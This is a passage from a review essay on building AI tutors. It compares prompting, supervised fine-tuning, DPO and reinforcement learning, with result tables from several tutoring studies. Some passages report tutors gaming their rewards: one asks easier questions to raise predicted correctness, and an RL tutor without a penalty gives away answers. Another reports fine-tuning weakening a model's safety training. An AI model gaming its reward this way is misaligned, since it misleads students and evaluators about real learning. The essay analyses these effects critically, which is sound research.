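| Experienced teacher | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4 without the steps | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with a teacher's decisions | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 making its own decisions | 1.05 | 0.84 |
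| GPT-4 with random decisions | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The steps closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and the teachers, even when GPT-4 made the decisions itself. Random decisions gave worse results than no steps, so the improvement came from choosing a strategy that fitted the mistake.

This is strong evidence against the idea that teachers' knowledge can't be written down, but it doesn't show that the steps captured all of that knowledge. The teachers' decisions were more varied than GPT-4's, and their replies still scored higher. Making its own decisions also let GPT-4 analyse the mistake before replying, which may have helped whatever the steps were. The raters judged single replies, so the test left out most of the timing problems that come up over a whole lesson.

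Teachers sometimes rate ordinary model replies highly. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared text excerpts without knowing the source, and most thought a language model matched or beat human tutors on several measures. This is a reason to doubt that a model's prompt needs a complete theory of teaching, although a good excerpt doesn't guarantee a good lesson.

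### Fine-tuning also needs a definition

Fine-tuning lets a developer show a model good teaching without describing it, but someone still has to decide which example conversations are good. Jurenka and colleagues acknowledge that even artificially generated training data reflects a human's view of what that data should look like, and that even the most talented teachers are unlikely to demonstrate perfect teaching.

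Their own training data included written norms. The conversations they recorded between human tutors and students were of uneven quality, so they also worked with teachers to write exemplary ones, using a list of behaviours each conversation should include, such as adjusting an explanation after the learner's feedback. The finished conversations contain details that the list leaves out, such as when to pause, and this is a real advantage of fine-tuning. But a behaviour that nobody listed or demonstrated will be missing from the training data, just as it would be from a prompt.

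The scores used to choose between tutors also depend on a definition. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* includes a five-point scale on which a tutor gets top marks for fully withholding the answer and asking a well-aimed question, and a 1 or 2 for an explanation that states the answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a child says that 15 − 6 is 11, and the experienced teacher counts down from 15 to 9 for the child. A developer who used the scale to pick training examples would give this reply a low score and discard it, even though it may be exactly what a child who can't count backwards needs to see.

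Experienced teachers often disagree about such cases. In TutorMoments, they disagreed about roughly a third of the moments, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that some teachers were judging slightly different points in the conversation. The teachers' descriptions overlapped even less on over-scaffolding. The accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report for their model judge imply that when at least one teacher described a tutor as over-scaffolding, a second teacher did so only about 41% of the time. Because the descriptions were free-form, some teachers may have noticed the problem without mentioning it.

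Disagreement among teachers is a problem for both methods. Fine-tuning on conversations from many teachers may produce a blend of styles that none of them would choose, and a prompt has to favour one view or stay vague. A teacher can at least read the prompt and change it.

One way to avoid the problem is to build a tutor around a single teacher. Jurenka and colleagues describe ShiffBot, a chatbot designed with the programming teacher Daniel Shiffman to use his materials and teaching style. In interviews, his students said it was helpful, but another teacher might want something quite different.

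Seven months after the first report, Google's team drew a different conclusion from the lack of an agreed standard. In *LearnLM* (2024), they called ideal tutoring behaviour "prohibitively difficult to define" and said it was best left to teachers and developers to specify. They expected prompting to remain the best way to do so. I think this conclusion is more natural, because it is risky to build one version of the best teaching into a model's weights if nobody can define what is best for everyone.

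### Three causes of the same bad reply

Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 writes that 3x = 25 and asks what to do next. The tutor replies that the student should have subtracted 5, so 3x = 15 and x = 5. The reply is correct, but the student has lost the chance to find the mistake. There are at least three possible causes, and they need different remedies.

The developer may never have stated the norm. If the prompt contains only "You are a friendly maths tutor. Keep replies short", a tutor that quickly corrects a student's mistake is following the prompt. The developer can add an instruction such as "When a student makes a mistake, ask a question that helps them find it." If the developer doesn't know what is missing, teachers can rewrite some of the tutor's replies and explain their changes, as they did for Wang and colleagues. When teachers can demonstrate a better reply but can't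 explain why it is better, example dialogues or fine-tuning make more sense than another rule.

Alternatively, the prompt may already contain that instruction, and the model may have failed to follow it. Explaining the norm further would lengthen the prompt, which could make this worse. The developer can test for this by removing every other instruction. If the model now asks a question, the rest of the prompt was probably causing the failure, and the developer can shorten the prompt, repeat the rule or check drafts before the student sees them. If the model still gives the answer, a better model or fine-tuning is more likely to help.

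The model may also have followed a norm at the wrong moment. For example, given the instruction "Let students find their own mistakes, but show them the step if they are stuck," it may have treated one wrong step as a sign that the student was stuck. Repeating the instruction won't help, because the model is already applying it. Banning explanations would cause the opposite error, in which the model keeps asking questions after a student has run out of patience.

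To time its help better, a tutor needs a clearer test of when the student needs it. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes a tutor that decides this from what the student has done so far. It tries up to three times to get the student to make a decision, first with a general prompt, then with a more specific one, and then with a demonstration on a parallel problem. If these fail, the tutor makes the decision itself and explains why.

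For the equation, the tutor might first ask what happened to the 5, then ask which operation would undo adding 5, and then solve 2x + 3 = 11 as an example. It would show the student the original step only after all three. This gives "stuck" a definition that software can check, but someone has to write the decision points for every task, which brings back some of the work of building rule-based tutors.

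Another option is to separate the decision about what to do from the wording of the reply. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring systems, describes a design called Evidence-Decision-Feedback, which has separate steps for handling evidence about the student, choosing an action and responding. A developer could then see whether the tutor misread the student or read the student correctly but chose the wrong action.

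A developer can't identify the cause of a bad reply from that reply alone, but a larger sample can narrow it down. Jurenka and colleagues had raters judge each reply twice, first on whether the tutor should show a certain behaviour at that point and then on whether it did. If a tutor almost never asks guiding questions, the instruction to ask them is probably missing or being ignored, and the developer can find out which by reading the prompt. If it asks plenty of them but at the wrong points, the problem is timing. If the raters can't agree on when the tutor should ask them, the school has to choose a norm before anyone can fix the tutor.

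## Fine-tuning on teaching dialogues

Several groups have fine-tuned models on tutoring conversations, and most report better teaching. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement a good prompt alone would have produced.

### One exchange as a training example

A student writes, "I took away 5 and got 3x = 15, but now I'm stuck," and the tutor replies, "Good, that step works. What would undo multiplying by 3?" In supervised fine-tuning, the context x is everything up to the end of the student's message, including any system prompt. The target y is the tutor's reply, split into tokens y_1 to y_T.

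The model reads the context and assigns a probability to every possible first token of the reply. Training looks up the probability of the token the tutor actually wrote. It then does the same for the second token, with the tutor's first token already in place, and so on to the end. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}; θ)

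Suppose that after "Good, that step works." the model gives a 60% probability to "Now", as in "Now divide both sides by 3", and 5% to "What". The tutor wrote "What", so this token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the sum. If the model had given "What" a 50% probability, the token would have added about 0.7.

The model computes a raw score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. The derivative of this token's loss with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the tutor wrote that token. That gives −0.95 for "What" and +0.60 for "Now". Training moves in the opposite direction, so it raises the score of "What" and lowers that of "Now". It traces these changes back to the weights and updates them:

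θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of derivatives for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.0001. With LoRA, only the numbers in the adapter change.

Each update has little effect, but training makes many of them. Because the same weights produce every reply, training the model to ask questions about equations can also make it more likely to ask questions about fractions or photosynthesis.

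A long conversation supplies many training examples, because each teacher turn can serve as one. Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) trained a model on *ConvoLearn*, a dataset of science lessons, to predict each teacher turn from everything before it. Developers usually leave the student's words out of the loss, so that the model uses them as context without learning to write them. In *CoDAE*, a project on training tutors to guide reasoning, Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues (2025) found that without this step their models sometimes wrote the student's messages instead of the tutor's.

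### Habits and faults arrive together

The loss covers every token of the reply, so the model can also learn habits that nobody listed or even noticed. If the tutors in the data tend to praise a particular step, stop after one question, and explain after a third failed attempt, training makes the model more likely to do the same in similar situations.

The fine-tuning loss does not distinguish a teacher's deliberate choices from accidental ones. "What could you do to both sides?" might be just as good a reply to a student stuck on an equation as the one the tutor wrote, but training makes it slightly less likely. The reason for a choice may also be missing from the text. If a tutor explained early because the student looked upset on camera, the transcript contains only the early explanation. Sharma and colleagues write that imitation teaches a model patterns but not their purpose.

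Google's team ran into this problem with its first data. The chats that Jurenka and colleagues recorded between paid tutors and learners included remarks such as "looks like our time is up". They used these conversations for the first two of their five models and then dropped them. The fifth model, LearnLM-Tutor, learned from four other sources:

- Role-played lessons, in which one model acted as the student and another as the tutor. When the student was about to make a mistake, the software told the tutor, which helped it respond to the right error.
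- Maths word problems with worked solutions, which a model turned into dialogues, one step per tutor turn.
- A small number of exemplary conversations that the team wrote with teachers. These counted extra in the final training mix.
- Safety examples specific to teaching.

Jurenka and colleagues found that the model mostly learned style from the teachers' conversations, such as how to encourage a student. The synthetic conversations helped more with substance, such as finding and correcting a mistake. However, the team changed several data sources at once between versions of the model, so it couldn't measure what each one contributed.

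Early versions also learned to ask unnecessary questions, which slowed learners down and frustrated them. The team steered later versions away from this, but LearnLM-Tutor then did worse than its predecessors at not giving answers away too quickly.

Filtering the training data can remove some faults before training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (Ross, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) describes GuideLM, a tutor built from the forum of an introductory programming course, where paid teaching assistants answer students' questions. Five senior assistants each read 500 question-and-answer pairs and together kept the 528 (21%) that were correct, self-contained and not over-helpful. Another 53% were wrong or unsuitable, and the rest had nothing to do with programming.

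### Educators' preferences and a shrinking gap

Jurenka and colleagues compared LearnLM-Tutor with a prompted model more carefully than many later studies did, though LearnLM-Tutor is now mainly of historical interest. Both tutors used Gemini 1.0, but only LearnLM-Tutor was fine-tuned. The other used a published tutoring prompt, apparently of the kind that tells the model to introduce itself and ask one question at a time.

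In the first test, learners chatted with a tutor for 45 minutes about an educational video and then rated the tutor. LearnLM-Tutor scored higher than prompted Gemini on most of the seven questions. The only statistically significant difference was that learners who used LearnLM-Tutor felt more confident about independently applying what they had learned. The test was small, with 27 ratings for LearnLM-Tutor and 33 for prompted Gemini.

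In a second test, people with graduate-level knowledge of a subject played students and worked through the same scenario with both tutors. Teaching experts then ranked the two conversations. Across 189 comparisons, they significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five questions, including which tutor was more like an excellent human tutor and which helped the student more. They had no preference on the fifth question, which was about accuracy.

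The same experts also scored each conversation on a detailed rubric, where only two differences were significant. LearnLM-Tutor was better at asking questions that made the student think and at giving the student chances to take part. Both are real improvements, but it is also fairly easy to request these behaviors in a prompt.

The comparison was slightly unfair to fine-tuning as well. The untuned Gemini had been trained by reinforcement learning on people's preferences, while LearnLM-Tutor had only imitated examples. Jurenka and colleagues suspect this is one reason LearnLM-Tutor seemed less encouraging, although that difference could be due to chance. Another possible reason is that its messages were shorter, averaging 298 tokens to Gemini's 423.

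They also admit that their training helped less as the underlying models improved. Their fourth model was built on PaLM 2, an older Google model, and far outperformed it on many measures. LearnLM-Tutor was basically the same tutor built on Gemini 1.0, but its lead over prompted Gemini was much smaller. Each new general-purpose model knew more and followed prompts better, so prompting alone could produce some of what the training had added.

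### Learning to talk less

Polygence's TeachLM used newer models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) and real lessons. Perczel and colleagues drew on more than 100,000 hours of sessions between students and expert tutors in over 150 subjects. They transcribed recordings of video calls and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to fix the grammar, cut interjections such as "yeah" and "gotcha", remove personal anecdotes and merge consecutive remarks by the same speaker into one turn.

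This makes the transcripts usable but also removes some of the habits that make real lessons worth learning from. A teacher can keep a student talking with a murmured "uh-huh" or put them at ease with an anecdote. Building rapport took up as much as a quarter of the first session in the projects that Perczel and colleagues analysed.

They compared human tutors with untuned models on six measures:

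| Measure | Human tutors | Most untuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student that the tutor uncovers | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding experience before a coding project | Nearly always | 50–80% of the time |

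The 100% is a reference point that no tutor would reach, because it counts whatever the student revealed in one particular human session.

After fine-tuning, the student's share of the words doubled and conversations lasted about 50% more turns. The tutors asked one or two questions at a time and found out more about the student. Their conversational style changed quickly, but they needed much more training to get better at uncovering the student's background, and they remained far from the human reference at this.

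Some of these gains overlap, because shortening the tutor's turns also raises the student's share of the words. If a student writes 25 words per turn and the tutor writes 225, the student's share is 10%. If the tutor cuts its turns to 100 words, the student's share doubles to 20% even though the student writes no more than before. Shorter turns also leave room for more turns. The headline result on student talk may therefore be largely due to the tutor learning to write less.

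Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that any model could in principle "ace" the six measures with the right rules in its prompt, such as always asking about coding experience before a coding project. They describe the measures as proxies and argue that optimising for them alone wouldn't guarantee good teaching. That is reasonable, but because prompting can raise the scores, the prompt given to the untuned models is very important. The paper doesn't provide one. It calls these models "off-the-shelf" and describes no tutoring instructions for them. If they had none, the comparison mainly shows that models don't talk like tutors when nobody has asked them to tutor.

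A prompt would probably have closed part of the gap. When Perczel and colleagues tried the learning modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, both typically asked exactly one question per message, which the researchers attributed to a line in the prompt. The learning modes were also less wordy than the ordinary models, though still too wordy, and they got worse as conversations went on. The newest reasoning models did better at checking coding experience without extra training, and GPT-5 did best of those tested.

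TeachLM is still decent evidence that fine-tuning on dialogues can teach a model several habits at once. The tutors in the transcripts asked about coding experience, and the model learned to do the same without anyone writing a rule for it. One version of the tuned model that the researchers singled out improved on all six measures, which a prompt writer would have had to think of individually.

The students in these tests were also fine-tuned models. An ordinary model playing a student wrote 66 words per turn when talking to GPT-4, while real students wrote about 25. Training on students' turns brought the simulation much closer to the real figure. Each result comes from 100 conversations, ten with each of ten simulated students. Staff members also tried TeachLM while pretending to be students and noticed shorter replies and more open questions. But the researchers describe even knowledgeable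 testers, themselves included, as "low-fidelity impersonators of students", so these impressions add little evidence.

### Better hints, more mistakes

GuideLM explains error messages to beginners learning the programming language C. An earlier version used untuned OpenAI models, which gave complete solutions in 48% of cases despite instructions not to. Ross and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on their 528 pairs for $250 in total, then compared each with its untuned original. All four models had the same short prompt, which gave them the role of a tutor and included the instructions "Do not fix the program. Do not give code."

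Three academics who knew the course rated the replies without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the share of replies with each property, in percentage points. Compile-time errors appear before a program runs, and run-time errors while it is running.

| Property of the reply | GPT-4o, compile-time | GPT-4o, run-time | GPT-4o mini, compile-time | GPT-4o mini, run-time |
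|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses few words | +57 | +58 | +57 | +59 |
| Gives Socratic guidance | +6 | +11 | +10 | +25 |
| Helps too much | −5 | −13 | −32 | −16 |
| Contains an inaccuracy | +19 | +25 | +28 | +30 |
| Makes correct suggestions | −11 | −22 | −20 | −32 |
| Explains the error completely | −18 | −34 | −28 | −46 |

Ross and colleagues describe the drawback as a "slight reduction in general accuracy", which seems to understate it. The percentages correspond to roughly 145 compile-time and 142 run-time replies per model. For GPT-4o, that means fine-tuning produced 23 more replies with Socratic guidance out of 287, and 64 more with an inaccuracy.

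The academics nevertheless ranked the tuned GPT-4o first more often than any of the other three models, for 45% of compile-time errors and 33% of run-time errors, where random ranking would give 25%. They evidently valued short replies highly. A beginner may have more trouble than an academic with a short hint that points to the wrong line.

Fine-tuning on teaching can reduce a model's other abilities because the same weights store everything it can do. The form of the data may have made this worse for GuideLM. A teaching assistant works out what is wrong with a program and then writes a two-line hint, but the forum contains only the hint. A model trained on programs paired with these hints learns to write the hint straight away. The untuned GPT-4o wrote longer explanations, which may have helped it work out the error.

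LearnLM-Tutor showed no similar loss. It matched Gemini on standard tests, scoring 72% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 33% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Jurenka and colleagues warn that such tests can miss damage because their format may bring back the model's original behaviour, so they also had people check facts in the tutoring conversations. The checkers fully verified 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's factual turns and 96% of Gemini's, a difference that could be due to chance. LearnLM-Tutor's training data included many maths dialogues built from known solutions, which may have protected its accuracy.

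### A small tuned model against larger prompted ones

Sharma and colleagues wanted a tutor that helps students develop their own ideas, for instance by asking what might have killed the dinosaurs before mentioning an asteroid. They had teachers give typed Earth science lessons to a simulated 12-year-old called Jamie. Each teacher practised particular approaches, such as asking for evidence or helping the student reflect on a mistake. The software counted keystrokes to catch teachers who pasted in AI-written text. After further checks by other teachers and by GPT-4o, 1,250 of the 3,076 lessons remained.

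The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the best of these lessons. Teachers then rated its conversations and those of other models from 1 to 5 without knowing which model produced each one. The paper has two versions, and their results differ a lot.

| Tutor | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 4.10 | 3.49 |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 2.59 | Not tested |
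| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.87 | 3.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not tested | 3.82 |

In the first version, the small tuned model easily beat Claude. In the revised version, the two performed about equally well, and Gemini was significantly better than the tuned model.

The change in prompts between the versions doesn't obviously explain this. At first, the untuned models received detailed instructions and sample exchanges from the dataset. Claude did better with the revised prompt, which had no examples and only named the teaching approach and a few requirements, such as asking at most two questions.

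A more likely explanation is the first test's cap of 45 tokens, or about 35 words, on every reply. The cap could have cut the other models off mid-sentence, whereas the tuned Mistral had learned from teachers' short typed messages. In the revised version's published excerpts, one of Claude's replies runs to about 50 words. Stronger competition may also have lowered the tuned model's score in that version. Teachers saw the tutors' replies side by side in the first test and probably judged each partly against the others.

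The revised result is still good for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training used a single graphics processor and adjusted a number of parameters equal to only about 0.5% of the model's total. The first version also found that the tutor did as well in physics, which it hadn't been trained on, as in Earth science. But the test conversations had only four turns, while the training lessons had 20, so the test is weak evidence of how the tutor would handle a whole lesson.

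A small classifier trained on earlier ratings scored the tuned Mistral more favorably than the teachers later did, giving it 4.25 out of 5. In a later check with different simulated students, the classifier gave the tutor its highest score when the student was bored and barely answered. Sharma and colleagues suspect a scoring error rather than better teaching.

### When training made a tutor worse

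Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each tuned model and its original with the same prompt, which told the model to guide students without revealing the answer. The training data came from real homework conversations, mostly in economics, between students and a tutor based on GPT-4. Because many of the students had written little more than "ok" or "idk", the researchers used a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, to rewrite the tutor's side as step-by-step guidance.

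The researchers also added hand-written replies to students who demanded the answer, said they didn't know or made threats. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged replies to 1,000 test messages. The table compares each untuned model with the version trained on all the data.

| Model | Gives the answer | Clarity (1–5) | Reasoning progression (1–5) | Helpfulness for learning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
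| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% → 51% | 4.78 → 4.34 | 4.58 → 4.31 | 4.13 → 3.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 28% | 4.79 → 4.83 | 4.79 → 4.81 | 3.89 → 4.05 |
| InternLM3 8B | 33% → 32% | 4.60 → 4.62 | 4.65 → 4.66 | 3.74 → 3.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% → 6% | 4.93 → 4.95 | 4.62 → 4.62 | 4.54 → 4.70 |

"Reasoning progression" measures whether a reply leads logically from what the student knows to what the student doesn't. Untuned Llama 3.1 scored higher than all four of its tuned versions on reasoning progression, clarity and helpfulness. It also gave away fewer answers than any of them, and the training meant to stop answer leakage more than doubled it.

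Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally reduced leakage. Fine-tuning on the full dataset reduced it in three of the four models, but the average across all four rose from 24% to 29% because Llama's leakage increased so much. The improvements for Qwen and Gemma were mostly small.

The researchers suggest that Llama could already give well-structured guidance and that fine-tuning disrupted this ability. A Qwen model also wrote most of the training data, and its style may have suited Qwen2.5 better. The judge belongs to the Llama family and might score untuned Llama's wording higher, which could explain part of the drop in clarity. This bias would not explain the leakage well, because whether a reply contains the answer has little to do with style.

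Fine-tuning weakened the safety training of another model, InternLM3. The untuned model resisted every prompt in a standard set designed to provoke bad behaviour, while the version trained on all the data resisted 71%.

This study is also a weak test of whether fine-tuning passes on teachers' unstated knowledge. Apart from the hand-written replies, the models learned from replies that another model wrote by following a prompt, so those replies could show good teaching habits only if the prompt had already produced them.

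### Finding dialogues and protecting students

Data from real tutoring conversations is scarce. In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues knew of only four open datasets of human tutoring, all with problems such as small size, poor teaching or noisy transcripts. The National Tutoring Observatory, a project led by American universities, plans to collect and release a million exchanges between teachers and students.

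Consent limits what data researchers can use. Ross and colleagues had ethics approval from their university and let lecturers withdraw their courses from the forum data, which ten did. Their software removed names, email addresses and student numbers. Yuan and colleagues kept only the conversations of students who had signed a consent form. Polygence relied on its terms of use, notified participants at the start of each recorded call and let them opt out. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model to simulate the student, Jamie, but Jamie's confusion may differ from a real child's.

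A model fine-tuned on anonymised dialogues can still learn how a particular student talks. Perczel and colleagues did this deliberately to build their simulated students. They gave each project an ID during training, and the model learned the habits of that project's teenage student. Putting the same ID in a later prompt made the model talk like that student again. A developer can delete an example dialogue from a prompt in seconds, but removing one from a fine-tuned model generally means training the model again without it.

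### What each tuned tutor had to beat

The studies differ most in what they compared the tuned tutor with.

| Study | Base model | Untuned comparison and its prompt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurenka and colleagues (LearnLM-Tutor) | Gemini 1.0 | Same model with a published tutoring prompt | Learners and teaching experts |
| Perczel and colleagues (TeachLM) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o | Same models, prompt not reported | Automatic counts and model judges, plus informal staff tests |
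| Ross and colleagues (GuideLM) | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Same models with the same short prompt | Three academics, blind |
| Sharma and colleagues, first version | Mistral 7B | Same model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions and examples | 31 teachers, blind |
| Sharma and colleagues, revised version | Mistral 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with short instructions | Teachers, blind |
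| Yuan and colleagues (CoDAE) | Four open models, 7–9 billion parameters | Same models with the same prompt | Llama 3.3 70B |

Most of these comparisons used the same base model, which is the harder condition to meet, but their choice of prompts was weaker. Giving both models an identical prompt shows what training adds to that prompt, but the untuned model depends on the prompt far more, because the tuned model has already learned much of the desired behaviour from its training data. A fair test would give the untuned model the best prompt its developers could write in the time they spent collecting and filtering that data. CS50's comparison came closest, and its fine-tuned model had no clear advantage over an untuned model given four examples in its prompt.

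GuideLM's largest gain by far was in using fewer words, but the prompt for the untuned models had no instruction about length. Adding "Use at most three sentences" to that prompt would have been an easy way to test whether the gain required training.

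## Training with preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning gives a reply the same weight in the loss whether it helped the student or confused them. The training data also contain no replies marked as bad, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, ran into these limits. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MathDial, a dataset of maths dialogues with crowd workers as tutors and GPT-3.5 as the student. GPT-4o then scored replies on a ten-point teaching rubric. The crowd workers' replies averaged 7.0 and the fine-tuned model's 4.7, while untuned Llama with the rubric in its prompt scored 7.2. Many crowd workers had just told the student to try again, and the model may have learned to do the same without learning when it was useful.

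### Pairs of better and worse replies

For preference training, the tutoring studies mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two replies relatively more likely. Let θ₀ be the weights before this stage, and let d(y) measure how far training has shifted the probability of a reply y:

d(y) = ln[p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀)]

For a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, the loss is

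L(θ) = −ln σ(β[d(y⁺) − d(y⁻)]),

averaged over all the pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25. The better reply is to ask what happened to the 5, and the worse one is to give the corrected solution. Before training, neither reply's probability has changed, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the solution, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1 and to 0.51 with β = 0.3. Because the same change lowers the loss more when β is larger, the model needs to change less and stays closer to its starting point.

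Scarlatos and colleagues collected four candidate tutor replies at each point in a dialogue: the crowd worker's reply, one from GPT-4o with the scoring criteria in its prompt, and one each from two small Llama models with a generic prompt. A separate model predicted how likely the student was to answer the tutor's next question correctly, and GPT-4o scored the teaching. The researchers ranked the candidates by the average of these two scores, which produced 9,662 training pairs.

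Before using the pairs, they trained Llama to imitate GPT-4o's replies. This raised its rubric score from 7.2 to 8.9, and DPO then raised it to 9.4, level with GPT-4o. DPO had a larger effect on the predicted chance of a correct answer, which reached 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a reasonably strong prompted baseline, since its prompt included the rubric and the aim of getting a correct answer.

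The trained tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct answer largely by asking easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen and told the student to use it. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" The student's predicted chance of answering correctly was 84% after the trained tutor's question, compared with 59% after GPT-4o's reply.

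Scarlatos and colleagues regard such questions as concrete and manageable, and say that most require more than simple arithmetic. But in this one, the tutor has already decided that the student should halve the cost, so the student only has to divide. A reward for correct answers on the next turn will tend to favour this kind of help. It would also discourage a tutor from pushing for rigor, since students are less likely to answer harder questions correctly.

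Two university students rated 50 sets of replies and scored the trained tutor higher than GPT-4o. But their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15, so the ratings are weak evidence that the trained tutor is better.

### Correcting maths mistakes

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, built preference pairs by adding faults to good replies. They started with 5,878 incorrect solutions written by language models, which stood in for students' work. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each, and GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions, each with a different fault: it contained a factual error, failed to identify the mistake, failed to address the misconception, revealed the answer or was unclear. This produced 29,390 pairs. The "unclear" versions were often harmless paraphrases, so those pairs counted half as much in training.

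The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 200,000 tutor replies, then applied DPO. In the versions below, the tuned models also received the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right. GPT-5 judged whether each of 1,000 replies was factually correct.

| Tutor | All replies | Student was wrong | Student was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 14% | 2% | 24% |
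| Qwen3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 60% | 40% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B, with DPO | 60% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B, with DPO on extra pairs | 70% | 57% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untuned | 38% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, supervised fine-tuning | 84% | 76% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with DPO | 67% | 71% | 63% |

For Qwen, DPO helped noticeably only after the researchers added 20,000 pairs in which the worse reply contained a wrong number. DPO made GPT-4.1-nano worse, mostly when the student was right, possibly because the original preference pairs all began with an incorrect solution. In one example, a student correctly calculates that a cake sale raised $221, and the tutor asks whether "23 slices of cheesecake" meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23.

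Ten language-technology students and professors also compared replies. They preferred the best Qwen tutor to GPT-5 in 19 of 35 dialogues (54%), but this sample is too small to establish a difference. Their most common objection to GPT-5 was that it revealed the final answer.

The tutoring prompt printed in the paper doesn't forbid giving the final answer. It instructs the tutor to guide a mistaken student "toward the correct reasoning". However, the prompt GPT-5 used to write the good replies for the training pairs included an instruction to withhold the final answer, and those replies became the standard for the other models. The comparison needed GPT-5 with that second prompt as a baseline, which would probably have been much harder to beat.

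Petukhova and colleagues acknowledge that the human evaluation was small and that their results concern the quality of replies, not learning. They used synthetic pairs because expert tutors would have been too expensive.

### A reward for the whole dialogue

Reinforcement learning can score a whole conversation once the tutor has finished it. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used this method to train TutorRL, the 7B tutor that Tio and colleagues later combined with a planner. Each round of training works as follows:

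1. The tutor, which starts as Qwen2.5 7B, discusses a maths problem with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, for up to 16 turns. Either side may open the conversation.
2. The student then attempts the problem eight times, with the conversation still in its input. The share of correct answers is r_sol.
3. A judge model, Qwen2.5 14B, checks the dialogue twice for answer leakage and twice for style and tone. The teaching score, r_ped, is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise.

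The paper combines the scores like this:

r(a_T | s_T) = r_sol(a_T | s_T) + (r_ped(a_T | s_T) − 1) · λ

Here a_T is the last message and s_T is everything before it, so together they make up the whole dialogue. If the judges accept the dialogue, the second term is zero and the reward is the student's success rate. If they reject it, the reward is lower by λ. Rejection therefore reduces the reward as much as a drop of λ in the student's success rate would.

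Consider three made-up dialogues about the same problem:

| What the tutor does | Correct attempts | Judges | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.75 | Reward, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 8 of 8 | Reject | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Guides the student | 4 of 8 | Accept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asks vague questions | 1 of 8 | Accept | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

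The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each dialogue's reward with the average for the same problem. It makes the tutor's messages more likely if the dialogue scored above average and less likely if it scored below. With λ = 0, only stating the answer earns an above-average reward, and with λ = 0.75, only guiding does. With λ = 1.5, both guiding and asking vague questions do, because the penalty for stating the answer lowers the average. This effect fades as the tutor stops stating answers and the average rises.

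The real system ran eight dialogues per problem and drew on 10,000 problems that the student model usually got wrong. A training run cost about $400 and required no human-written dialogues.

### What the reward changed

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems. They measured how much the student's success rate rose after the conversation and used Gemma 3 27B, a judge from a different model family, to check for leaked solutions.

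| Tutor | Rise in student success (points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on accepted dialogues | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| DPO on whole dialogues | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7 | 61.0% |
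| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

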